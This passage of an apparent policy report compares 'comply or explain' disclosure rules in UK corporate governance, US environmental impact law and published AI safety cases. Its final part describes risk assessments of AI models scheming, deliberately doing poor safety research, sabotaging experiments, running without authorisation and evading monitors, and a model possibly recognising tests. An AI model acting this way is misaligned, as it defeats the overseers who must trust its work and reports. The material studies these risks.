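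The FRC has also relaxed its expectations slightly. In 2021 it gave companies some discretion over how fully to address each criterion but expected them to address all five, and it told them to explain any indefinite departure afresh every year. The 2026 version calls the criteria a "helpful checklist" and omits both instructions.

### More compliance, or more box-ticking?

Defenders of comply or explain can point to high compliance rates. Hinks (2015), in *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*, reports that 94% of companies followed all, or all but one or two, of the Code's provisions in 2014. Sir Win Bischoff, who chaired the FRC at the time, argued that the method allowed more demanding standards than hard rules could. The changes to directors' contracts and pensions support his argument. Both changes disadvantaged executives, yet they spread through most large companies within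 several years of a new provision. In cases like these, the right to explain gave a grace period to companies that couldn't change their contracts immediately.

This evidence has gaps. The studies don't compare companies under a code with similar companies that had none, and boards had other reasons to improve their governance after Enron and WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002. The FRC also found, when it checked, that some companies had falsely claimed to comply.

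The less flattering reading is that companies comply because investors distrust those that don't. The chairman of the publisher Informa complained in 2005 that some shareholder organisations at best ignored explanations and at worst criticised companies for not ticking every box. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under ‘comply or explain’?* (2012), a report on meetings between companies and large investors, advised companies to write stronger explanations, partly because box-ticking shareholders would be less likely to reject them. FRC (2026) acknowledged that companies, investors and their advisers had come to view departures from the code with suspicion. As a result, companies declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve their shareholders better, and publish boilerplate reports.

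Both readings are probably right, since the same suspicion that makes companies comply also gives them little reason to explain themselves well. The evidence that compliance rose is fairly strong. The evidence that this did any good is much weaker, because full compliance wasn't associated with significantly higher returns, and the evidence that shareholders hold companies to account for their explanations is weaker still.

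Faure-Grimaud and colleagues propose a way to judge whether the right to explain is worth having for a given provision. They divide the number of specific explanations by the number of departures with no explanation. A high ratio means companies use the flexibility mostly for good reasons, and a ratio below one means more companies ignore the provision than give a specific explanation for departing from it. The ratio was below one for three of the eight provisions, including the one that non-executives should make up at least a third of the board. Because 98% of companies already met that standard, the researchers thought little would be lost by making it compulsory.

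### When the missing item is a probability

Mark Babington, an executive director at the FRC, says that clear and meaningful explanations are "just as valid as compliance". That makes sense for company boards, because the purpose of the Code is good governance, which companies can achieve in several ways. A company with a long-serving chair can appoint a strong senior independent director to keep the chair in check, and may end up with a better board than a company that followed every provision.

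In corporate governance, a good explanation can be an adequate substitute for compliance. An explanation for a missing risk estimate can't replace the estimate in the same way. Even if it were honest, specific and well written, it would tell readers why the estimate is missing, but not whether the risk was tiny or alarming.

The FRC's second and third criteria would therefore have to apply differently to AI developers. The alternative arrangement could be an upper limit on the risk, or a measured success rate for one step of the attack, but either would usually be a partial substitute. The third criterion would then matter most. A board that departs from a provision may reasonably conclude that the departure creates hardly any risk, but a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its model is can't conclude this. It should explain how it has allowed for its ignorance, for example by limiting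 who can use the model.

Compliance is also easier to verify in corporate governance than in AI risk estimation. Anyone can look up when a chair joined the board and expose a false claim of compliance, but no register shows whether an estimated annual risk of 0.5% is correct. When suspicious investors pushed British companies to comply, the companies had to appoint directors and change contracts, whereas the same pressure on AI developers might only lead them to produce more estimates.

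Explanations would probably also be far more common in AI, since developers can seldom give a number. By 2004, the British companies in the sample departed from fewer than one provision in ten, so departures stood out and shareholders had little to read. Even with about one explanation per company each year, investors mostly failed to read them. A longer and more technical set seems unlikely to get closer attention unless somebody has the job of reading it.

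The Listing Rules' climate requirements are a closer parallel. The FCA expects listed companies to make a set of recommended climate disclosures or explain which ones are missing and why. A company that omits a disclosure must also state what it is doing to be able to make it in future, and by when. The FCA ordinarily accepts gaps only where a company has transitional difficulty in getting data or building models. Even then, it expects the company to disclose how it governs and manages climate risks, since this doesn't require a model. The proposed rule for AI similarly distinguishes between a written account and a numerical estimate.

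The FCA treats the difficulty as temporary, but that is true of only some AI risks. The FRC's fourth criterion also covers difficulties that may last. A company whose departure is indefinite should say so and explain what future circumstances would make it reconsider.

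## What happened when environmental impact statements had to explain missing information?

The climate rules for listed companies treat a missing estimate as temporary, whereas US environmental law has had to deal with gaps that may never close. From 1979, if an agency wanted to go ahead with a project whose harm it couldn't estimate, a federal regulation required it to describe the worst that might happen. From 1986, agencies instead had to explain the missing information and evaluate whatever evidence they had. This regulation is the closest precedent for the proposed rule, and it has a long record in court.

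### A duty to look before acting

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS) for some of their actions. An EIS may cover an agency's own project, such as a dam, or a permit for somebody else's, such as a ski resort. The EIS describes the likely impacts and compares the project with alternatives. Members of the public can comment on a draft, and opponents can sue if they think the analysis is inadequate.

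Under NEPA, an agency that has properly identified and evaluated environmental damage may still decide that other values outweigh it, as Aagaard (2012) explains in *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA*. The proposed rule for AI would similarly allow a developer to publish an alarming assessment and release the model anyway.

Agencies soon faced impacts they couldn't predict. In 1973 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency "need not foresee the unforeseeable", but couldn't avoid writing an EIS just because it required some forecasting. Judges called this the "rule of reason". The rule didn't specify how much an agency had to write about what it didn't know. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that oversees NEPA, tried to settle this in 1978 with regulation 1502.22.

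### The worst case

The Council later reprinted the 1978 version in the Federal Register (1985), the US government's official journal. An agency that lacked information about a significant harm had to:

1. disclose the gap
2. fill it, if the information was essential to choosing among alternatives and the cost wasn't exorbitant
3. otherwise, weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm
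4. if it went ahead, include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

The official record contains no explanation of why the Council chose to require worst-case analysis. By 1985 the Council's best guess was that the drafters wanted to stop agencies from giving uncertainties no weight. EFSA warns its food assessors about much the same mistake.

*Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) describes an example from the Council's guidance. An agency plans a facility that draws in cooling water, but doesn't know how many young fish would be sucked in with it. The agency has to consider the possibility that the whole local fishery will be lost.

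*Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983) was the first appeals court decision to apply the requirement. The Army Corps of Engineers wanted to permit a deepwater port at Galveston, Texas, but its models could predict the spread of spilled oil for only 24 hours, according to *The NEPA Worst Case Analysis Regulation* (Rosenbaum, 1984). The court ordered the Corps to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in the bay. It accepted that such an accident was unlikely, but required the Corps to say so in its analysis rather than leave the accident out.

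The main uncertainty in Galveston was how bad a spill would be, whereas in the forests of Oregon it was whether there would be any harm at all. The Bureau of Land Management was spraying herbicides there that might cause cancer, and it assumed that a safe dose existed, although nobody had established one. In *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the worst-case analysis had to assume there was no safe dose. Rosenbaum explains that a court would normally let an agency choose any reasonable scientific assumption, but an agency analysing the worst case had to use the worst assumption that was still reasonable.

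An agency with little evidence had to consider more bad outcomes than one with strong evidence. Under a comparable AI rule, a developer that couldn't rule out an attack on payment systems would have to describe a successful attack and indicate how likely it was.

### Why the Council changed its mind

In 1983 the Council proposed guidance that would have excused agencies from analysing events with an extremely low probability. Nicholas Yost, who had led the drafting of the 1978 regulations, objected strongly in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (Yost, 1983). He pointed out that nobody would build a nuclear plant with a 60% chance of melting down within ten years. Worst-case analysis was meant for the improbable catastrophes that the guidance would exclude. The Council withdrew the guidance, then began replacing the worst-case requirement itself.

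The Council's main argument was that a worst case analysis has no natural end, because anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, wrote to the Council that the requirement had no discernible link to the disciplines that study uncertainty, so it was not surprising that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The Council also criticised the herbicide ruling, which had forced the Bureau to analyse a cancer risk that it considered pure guesswork, and argued that agencies were spending time and money on analyses that didn't help anyone make a decision.

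Yost thought the burden was small. Agencies filed 1,033 EISs in 1981, including drafts and supplements, which he estimated covered fewer than 500 projects. Opponents filed 114 NEPA lawsuits that year, and fewer than five published decisions involved worst-case analysis in the regulation's first four years. His figures suggest that the requirement had not overwhelmed the courts, but they leave out whatever agencies spent on analyses that nobody challenged.

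Tutchton (1989), in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, argues less charitably that the Council dropped the requirement because it worked. In his account, agencies disliked publishing bad outcomes that could turn the public against their favourite projects, so they pressed the Council for a change. Tutchton did most of his research while working for an environmental group's legal fund, and he infers the agencies' motives more than he documents them. But the Council itself acknowledged that agencies had asked it to act.

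Rosenbaum (1985) observes in *Amending CEQ's Worst Case Analysis Rule* that NEPA lawsuits are often tactical, and that plaintiffs may fight over procedure when they really want the agency to abandon the project. A requirement to describe the worst case would have suited these plaintiffs whether or not it improved the analysis.

### Four steps instead

The Council published its replacement in the Federal Register (1986). Agencies still had to disclose gaps and fill the essential ones if the cost wasn't exorbitant. If they couldn't get the information, because it cost too much or nobody knew how, the EIS had to contain:

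1. a statement that the information was incomplete or unavailable
2. an explanation of its relevance to the possible harm
3. a summary of the existing credible scientific evidence
4. the agency's own evaluation of the impacts, based on methods that scientists generally accept.

Catastrophes with a low probability stayed in scope, as long as the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence and not on "pure conjecture".

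| | 1978 version | 1986 version |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the gap | Required | Required |
| Obtain essential information unless the cost is exorbitant | Required | Required |
| Weigh the need for the project against the risk | Required in the EIS | Left until after the EIS |
| Describe the worst case | Required | Dropped |
| Indicate a probability | Required for the worst case | Optional |
| Summarise the credible evidence | Not specified | Required, including responsible opposing views |

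The Council's decision on probabilities matters most for AI. Someone asked the Council to make agencies state how probable each impact was. The Council declined, but encouraged agencies to do so when the data were "relatively reliable" and would help readers. It also refused to prescribe risk assessment or any other method, because the missing information varied so much and a required method might soon be outdated. An agency therefore had to explain why the missing information mattered, but it could evaluate a catastrophe entirely in words without explaining why it gave no probability.

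The regulation was stricter than the proposed rule in one respect, because an agency had to look for essential information before it could explain the lack of it. The Council meant "exorbitant" to be a high bar, and restored the word after critics called its proposed replacement lax. But it didn't intend agencies to weigh the cost of a study against the severity of the harm. That policy would suit catastrophic AI risks poorly, because a developer should spend more on investigating an attack that could kill thousands than one that would cost a bank a week's profit.

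The requirement to report responsible opposing views was an improvement. An agency had to report the credible alternatives and then say which view it accepted, because the Council didn't want it to select the one theory that supported its plans.

Tutchton argued that the Council had mostly just removed an embarrassing name, since improbable catastrophes were still covered. The herbicide case suggests that the change went deeper. The Ninth Circuit had treated the lack of a proven safe dose as a reason to include the risk of cancer, but under the 1986 version an agency could leave that risk out if it found no credible evidence for it. Newer technologies have less evidence of the harm they can do, so whether an agency had to address that harm would depend on whether a plausible theory counted as credible evidence. It could have counted, because the Council's wording allowed for "theoretical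 approaches".

### How the explanations fared in court

The Ninth Circuit rejected the Council's repeal of the worst-case analysis requirement. The Forest Service planned to permit a ski resort on a mountain above the Methow Valley in Washington State, near the winter range of a herd of about 30,000 mule deer, without knowing how the resort and the development it attracted would affect the herd. The court ordered the Service to find out or prepare a worst-case analysis. It reasoned that the 1978 regulation only restated what earlier court decisions required, so the Council had no power to repeal the requirement.

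The Supreme Court disagreed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* on 1 May 1989. Earlier decisions had required agencies to describe impacts even when there was substantial uncertainty, but had not required them to do so by analyzing a worst case. The Court added that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

Atkinson, Canter and Ravan (2006), in *The influence of incomplete or unavailable information on environmental impact assessment in the USA*, searched a legal database for NEPA cases that mentioned incomplete or unavailable information and found 21 in the appeals courts and 21 in the district courts. None was exclusively about missing information, so an agency could win or lose for reasons unrelated to how well it had explained a gap.

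Official surveys of NEPA litigation come closer to isolating the issue, because they count rulings that faulted an EIS for lacking essential information. The 2001 figures come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA Litigation Surveys*, and the 2009 figures come from the Department of Energy (2013). The 2007 figures use the same categories.

| Year | Findings that an EIS was adequate | Findings of a fault | Faults for missing essential information |
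|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 25 | 23 | 5 |
| 2007 | 29 | 35 | 17 |
| 2009 | 21 | 20 | 5 |

Missing information accounted for between a fifth and a half of the faults in these years, so judges were willing to enforce the duty. The surveys don't separate agencies that should have collected more data from those that explained a real gap badly.

Across all issues, agencies win more NEPA cases than they lose. Swartz's *Recent NEPA Cases (2005)* reports that they prevailed in 13 of 20 substantive decisions in 2005, and The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* reports that they won 71% of challenges to energy projects. Over one 13-year period, opponents challenged only about one in 450 NEPA decisions in court.

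The rulings are hard to predict. Aagaard finds that some judges excuse an agency from discussing a risk because it is "remote and speculative", while others insist on a "hard look" at a similar risk. The Ninth Circuit required nuclear regulators to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a nuclear site, but the Third Circuit did not.

Judges also differ in how closely they examine the science. Feldman and Nichols, in *NEPA's Scientific and Information Standards*, describe a Ninth Circuit ruling against the Forest Service for predicting soil damage from logging with a model it had not checked against representative samples from the area. A dissenting judge objected that her colleagues were now judging the agency's science themselves. In 2008 a larger panel of the same court overruled the decision in *Lands Council v. McNair*.

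Under *McNair*, however, critics can still force an agency to address a specific uncertainty. The court held that the Forest Service didn't have to disclose every uncertainty, but did have to respond when outsiders raised significant ones and backed them up. This depends on outsiders seeing a draft while the agency can still change its mind, but AI developers often publish their assessments on the day they release the model.

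The threat of lawsuits also has a downside. Aagaard collects complaints from legal scholars that agencies pad their EISs with boilerplate and every conceivably relevant fact, mainly to defend themselves if they are sued. Enforcement gave agencies a stronger reason to write something about each gap than to think about it.

### The reviews before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The well leaked for 87 days and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil, by the government's estimate. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had considered the environmental risks at three stages:

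| Stage | Type of review |
|---|---|
| Leasing programme for the Gulf, 2007 | Full EISs |
| The lease sale that included BP's site, 2007 | A shorter environmental assessment |
| BP's plan for the well, 2009 | None, because the Service applied a "categorical exclusion" for routine activities |

The Service had considered oil spills. In one assessment, it estimated that a large spill from a platform would be no more than 1,500 barrels. In another, it estimated that the most likely large spill would be 4,600 barrels and expected most of the oil to disperse within ten days. The actual spill was more than 1,000 times larger than the second estimate.

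Regulation 1502.22 applied only when an agency recognised that it lacked information. The Service had decades of spill records from which to work out a typical size, so it could easily believe that nothing was missing. But the typical size is a poor guide to the worst spills. In an invented example, 99 out of 100 large spills release 4,600 barrels each and one releases 5 million. The most likely size is 4,600 barrels, but the average is about 55,000, and the worst spill accounts for 92% of the oil.

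The Service also could not have dismissed a huge blowout as conjecture, because the Ixtoc well, in the Mexican part of the Gulf, had released roughly 3 million barrels of oil in 1979 and 1980.

The timing of the reviews made things worse. In a 1984 case about drilling off Alaska, the Ninth Circuit let the government postpone its analysis of a worst-case spill until after it sold the leases, when it would know more about the drilling plans. That delay is reasonable if somebody does the analysis later, but at Macondo the Service excluded the later stage from review. Regulation 1502.22 didn't apply at that stage because the Council had confined it to full EISs.

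The proposed rule for AI would avoid part of this problem because it would apply whether or not a developer admitted to a gap. But the Service made its error even though it gave numbers, and a developer could repeat that error while appearing to comply if it published the most likely loss from a cyberattack but not the worst plausible one. It could also postpone a difficult assessment from training to release, then treat the release as a routine update.

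### Did the predictions come true?

NEPA does not generally require agencies to check their forecasts afterward, which Aagaard notes gives agencies more reason to be optimistic. Researchers have had to check the forecasts themselves, and have done so for only a small share of projects.

*Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (Culhane, Friesema and Beecher, 1987) compared 239 forecasts from 29 American environmental impact statements with what happened. Few were plainly wrong, but many were so vague that they would have fitted a wide range of outcomes. For example, a forecast that a dam would have "some effect on fish" would be correct whether the dam killed 2% of the fish or 80%.

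*How Accurate Are Environmental Impact Predictions?* (Buckley, 1991) examined only Australian predictions that were quantified and testable. Their average accuracy was 44%, where 100% would mean that the actual impact matched the prediction, so they were often wrong by a factor of two or more. Accuracy was 53% when the impact was milder than predicted and 33% when it was worse, which is when errors did the most damage.

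These results are old and mostly concern ordinary impacts such as pollution levels, which are much easier to predict than catastrophes. They do show that numerical predictions are useful even when they are inaccurate, because Buckley could measure how wrong they were, which nobody could do for a prediction like "some effect on fish".

### Should agencies describe the worst case?

The Deepwater Horizon spill and the Fukushima nuclear meltdowns a year later led several American legal scholars to call for the return of worst-case analysis. Aagaard gives three reasons not to bring it back.

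The worst case is hard to define. Some physicists have considered whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. It is hard to imagine a worse outcome, but most physicists dismiss it as too unlikely. A sensible rule would have to account for probability as well as severity, and it would then lose the simplicity that makes worst-case analysis attractive.

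Environmental planning also involves so many uncertainties that worst-case assumptions would compound. If an analyst sets each of five independent assumptions at a level with a 5% chance of being exceeded, the chance that all five are exceeded is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. A reader who saw only the result might not realise how extreme it was.

Aagaard's remaining objection is that agencies and their opponents are likely to argue about which scenario is the worst when they should be planning for a range of outcomes. Agencies want their projects to succeed and tend to play down unlikely disasters, while opponents tend to play them up. The public may also react to the possibility of a disaster, however improbable it is.

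Defenders of worst-case analysis mostly want a narrower requirement than the one he attacks. Holly Doremus, who called for its return eleven days after the blowout, would apply it only to uncertain or low-probability risks of disaster. Daniel Farber would have agencies consider a catastrophe whenever there is a credible argument that it could happen. He accepts that candour about uncertainty gives opponents arguments to use, but doesn't think this is necessarily bad.

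Aagaard replies that a risk can be credible and still negligible, such as a catastrophic earthquake in Pennsylvania. He is right, but a paragraph explaining why an earthquake is negligible costs very little, while leaving out a blowout can cost a great deal. A small risk can also become a large one through repetition. According to Exxon, about 9,000 tankers had passed safely through Prince William Sound in Alaska before the Exxon Valdez ran aground there in March 1989 and spilled over ten million gallons of oil. If each voyage has a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster (an assumed figure), the chance of at least one disaster in 9,000 voyages is:

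1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 59%

An agency that assessed one voyage at a time would find the risk remote every time, even if an accident was likely over all the voyages combined. Similarly, a harm that is unlikely in any single use of an AI model can become likely when millions of people use it.

Aagaard's best evidence is BP's spill planning. The Clean Water Act already required oil companies to plan for a worst-case spill, and BP's plan for Macondo gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, more than twice the actual flow rate. Yet its response plan for the Gulf listed walruses among the local wildlife. The presidential commission that investigated the spill found that neither BP, in writing the plan, nor the Service, in approving it, "evidenced serious attention to detail". Aagaard concludes that the problem was poor compliance, and that another worst-case requirement in NEPA wouldn't have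 fixed it.

That is a good argument against expecting much from a worst-case number alone, but it applies equally to his own proposal. He would have agencies choose which risks to discuss by weighing their probability, severity and uncertainty together, then explain how each uncertainty affects the decision. An agency that overlooks a mention of walruses in a plan for the Gulf of Mexico could write that explanation carelessly too.

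One of Aagaard's suggestions is very close to comply or explain. If a commenter proposes a useful method for analysing an uncertainty and the agency doesn't use it, he thinks it is reasonable to make the agency explain why. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that gave no number would have to explain why it didn't use a specific method that an outside expert says would produce one. A stock answer about immature science would look much weaker then.

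There is some evidence that considering improbable disasters can change practice. Yost recounts that US nuclear regulators long treated the most severe class of reactor accident as too improbable to analyse. In 1980 they began to require environmental reviews to consider such accidents. The worst-case regulation had come into force in 1979, but the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that same year probably influenced the regulators more.

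### What is left after 2025

The Council's regulations always had a weak legal basis. Congress never gave the Council the power to make binding rules, as Aagaard notes, so its authority over other agencies came from an executive order that President Carter issued in 1977. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the Council withdrew all its NEPA regulations, effective 11 April. By then the provision on missing information had a new number, 1502.21, and a 2020 revision had replaced "exorbitant" costs with the weaker term "unreasonable", but the four steps remained. No regulation now imposes them across the government, although individual agencies can keep them in their own procedures.

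NEPA itself remains in force, so agencies must still prepare an EIS for major actions and cover the reasonably foreseeable effects. Congress's 2023 amendments also require them to use reliable data and protect the scientific integrity of the analysis. The early court decisions that barred agencies from avoiding forecasting still stand, and so does the ruling in *Methow Valley* that NEPA doesn't require a worst-case analysis.

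Challenging a weak explanation has become harder, though. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided by the Supreme Court on 29 May 2025, opponents of an 88-mile railway in Utah argued that its EIS should have said more about the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Court ruled unanimously for the railway's supporters. The majority held that judges should defer to an agency's choices about the depth and breadth of its analysis if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness", and that a flaw in an EIS doesn't necessarily invalidate the project's approval. An agency that explains a gap in two vague paragraphs can still lose in court, but its opponents now have to show that the explanation was unreasonable, and the project may go ahead even if they succeed.

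## How do published AI safety cases handle risks they do not quantify?

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published long documents arguing that its AI models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They resemble environmental impact statements, except that Anthropic designed the format itself. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also published assessments. All three companies state their main conclusions in words rather than numbers, and later events have tested some of Anthropic's conclusions.

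### Claims, arguments and evidence

Some of these documents are safety cases, a format that engineers have long used for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms. A safety case opens with a claim, for example that a plant is acceptably safe to run under stated conditions. An argument breaks the claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. A good safety case also states and answers the counter-arguments that would weaken the claim if true.

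The diagram simplifies one argument from Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and adds an objection that METR raised when it reviewed the report.

Anthropic argues that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research is very low, because a model that can't replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic is far from automating research in any important field. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff and reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. However, the lowest probability that staff could choose was "under 50%", which weakens this evidence because those who chose it may still have thought there was a substantial chance that the model could.

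This layout helps critics find the weak point. They could reject the survey, or accept it and still think AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing anyone.

Arguments that an AI model is safe usually claim that the model can't cause a given harm, that it has no tendency to try, or that safeguards will stop it if it does. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used the first argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They wrote five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of whether it understands its own situation. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. None of the models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability.

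The argument uses "almost certainly" instead of a number, but it has a clear limit, since it stops working for any model that passes the tests. It also doesn't cover a model that does harm without hiding it.

Sam Bowman led the work on Anthropic's first report of this kind. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) finds the three-pillar approach inadequate for today's models, which can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them. Anthropic therefore relies on all three pillars at once in its reports.

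### "Very low but not negligible"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act against its developer's intentions in a way that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. The analysis took six months, drew on hundreds of people and covered nine possible routes to catastrophe in 60 pages.

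An internal team and METR both reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report. Anthropic (2025) let them read the passages redacted from the public version and asked whether each redaction was appropriate. After the reviews, it edited the report to describe the situation more clearly but added no new safeguards. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also meant the verdict to apply to future models within a stated scope.

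In February 2026 Anthropic widened the exercise to four risks:

| Risk | Verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model inside an organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | Very low |
| Existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

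Anthropic had announced that these reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The verdicts in the table don't quantify risk, but the supporting arguments include some numbers. For instance, Anthropic estimates that a model deliberately doing poor work on safety research would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time an experiment takes.

It also estimates relative risk. If sabotage by AI models raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe risks themselves. This calculation doesn't require knowing how likely a catastrophe is, so a developer that can't justify a probability estimate could often still offer a similar comparison.

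For sabotage, Anthropic describes eight routes to disaster and grades each one. Three of them show how the grades work:

| Route | How often the model must misbehave | How hard that is | Reassurance from the model's tendencies | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Often | Easy | Strong | Weak |
| Spoiling a few important safety experiments | Rarely | Hard | Moderate | Moderate |
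| Running without authorisation inside Anthropic for a long time | Fairly often | Hard | Moderate | Weak |

A reader learns much more from these grades than from "very low". The first row shows that Anthropic relies mostly on trusting its models not to slack off, because it doubts it would catch them if they did. But Anthropic gives no rule for combining the grades, so readers can't tell whether a strong factor and a weak one together count for more than two moderate ones.

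Anthropic also names four "load-bearing" supports for its conclusion: what it expected before training, its tests of the model's alignment, its safeguards, and the limits of the model's abilities. A substantial change in any of these could substantially raise the risk.

Describing risk in words rather than numbers is least useful at the end of the summary, where Anthropic concludes that its work so far passes a "societal cost-benefit test". Someone might consider an annual chance of catastrophe very low whether it was 0.001% or 1%, but the expected harm would differ by a factor of 1,000, which could easily reverse the result of the test.

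### What METR disputed

Most of Anthropic's tests of research ability could no longer distinguish between strong models because the tests had become too easy, so the company relied mainly on a staff survey to rule out dangerous automation by Opus 4.6. The important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

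METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. Five of the 16 respondents at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers were reassuring. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. The survey's opening line also told staff that their answers would help with "ruling out" a dangerous level of ability.

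The answer options mattered more, because the lowest one covered everything below 50%. Fifteen people who put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as fifteen who put it at 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write in any percentage. Anthropic could easily have gotten a rough number, at least for this one step, but its form didn't collect the percentages.

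METR disputed the argument as well as the evidence, saying that progress could become much faster without full automation if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early warning for other fields, but wanted to see a case for it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report. The conclusion may have been right, but the report did not support it adequately, and a reader without METR's tests could not have known whether it was right.

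The changes that followed were small. Anthropic had written that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. In an updated version of its review, METR dropped two objections but kept its criticisms of the survey and the argument. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, a power that METR hopes to limit in future, but it let METR publish without redactions.

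In March, METR (2026) had also reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed with that report's conclusion too, but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The model may have recognised that it was being tested in some cases, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR (2026) called several of the supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It reached the same conclusion about the original report and a revised version.

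Anthropic's next report, on Claude Mythos Preview in April, rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models, which at least shows the direction of change. Anthropic later clarified in a list of changes that its testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system.

### A formula filled in with words

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report runs to 186 pages and sets out its reasoning much more formally. Its section on misalignment defines risk as the total expected harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic splits the risk into three factors:

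risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

This has the same shape as the SaferAI researchers' model of ransomware attacks. But where they entered ranges and probability distributions, Anthropic entered words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm low | Likely |
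| Unknown, and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, and present only in particular situations | Expected harm low, with less confidence | Likely |

Verbal estimates such as "very unlikely" cannot be multiplied because they have no fixed value. For the second row, suppose that safeguards would fail to prevent 40% of the harm (all figures here are invented). The risk is then 4% if "very unlikely" means 10%, and 0.04% if it means 0.1%. Both readings fit the words, but the results differ by a factor of 100.

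Verbal ratings also make inconsistencies harder to spot than numbers do. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately builds into a model as "low". The total risk includes this one, so it can't be smaller. Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" for the total risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic said it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. thezvi noticed the inconsistency, which would have been obvious if Anthropic had put the part at 0.5% and the total at 0.1%. Perhaps Anthropic used the two terms loosely, since it has no strict definition of either.

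thezvi accepts many of the individual claims but would lean towards calling the overall risk "medium". His main objection is to the list of eight routes to disaster, which Anthropic treats as representative of all the others. A developer that lists eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with each has shown that it can handle dangers it thought of. That is weak evidence about the rest.

For automated research, Anthropic came close to giving the explanation that the proposed rule would require. It wrote that the probabilities are difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". It added that impacts on the scale it fears are "at least plausible" once AI can do nearly everything that human researchers do.

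Anthropic's explanation is more candid than silence. But one of its reasons, difficulty, is boilerplate, and the other, disagreement among its experts, is a poor reason to publish nothing, because the company could report the range of their views.

Elsewhere in the same section, Anthropic does report a measure that readers can track. It tested how often its models could find the root cause of past technical problems at the company, excluding problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. That figure is a judgement, but outsiders can compare new scores with it and ask why Anthropic chose it. They will need to, because Anthropic's older tests no longer register improvements, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan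 to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports, and this makes Anthropic less confident in its assessment of Model 2. Benzinga (2026) reports that the verdict on automated research rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal documents and messages. The model took 24 minutes and first noted its conflict of interest. According to The Next Web, it found the misalignment section candid overall but "more reassuring than the full record supports" in one part. It also disclosed that senior staff had argued both for and against raising the risk rating. Readers wouldn't otherwise have known about this disagreement, because Anthropic's published verdict was again a single word. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without addressing them at length. No outside organisation had reviewed the report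 before publication.

### When a refusal counts as a success

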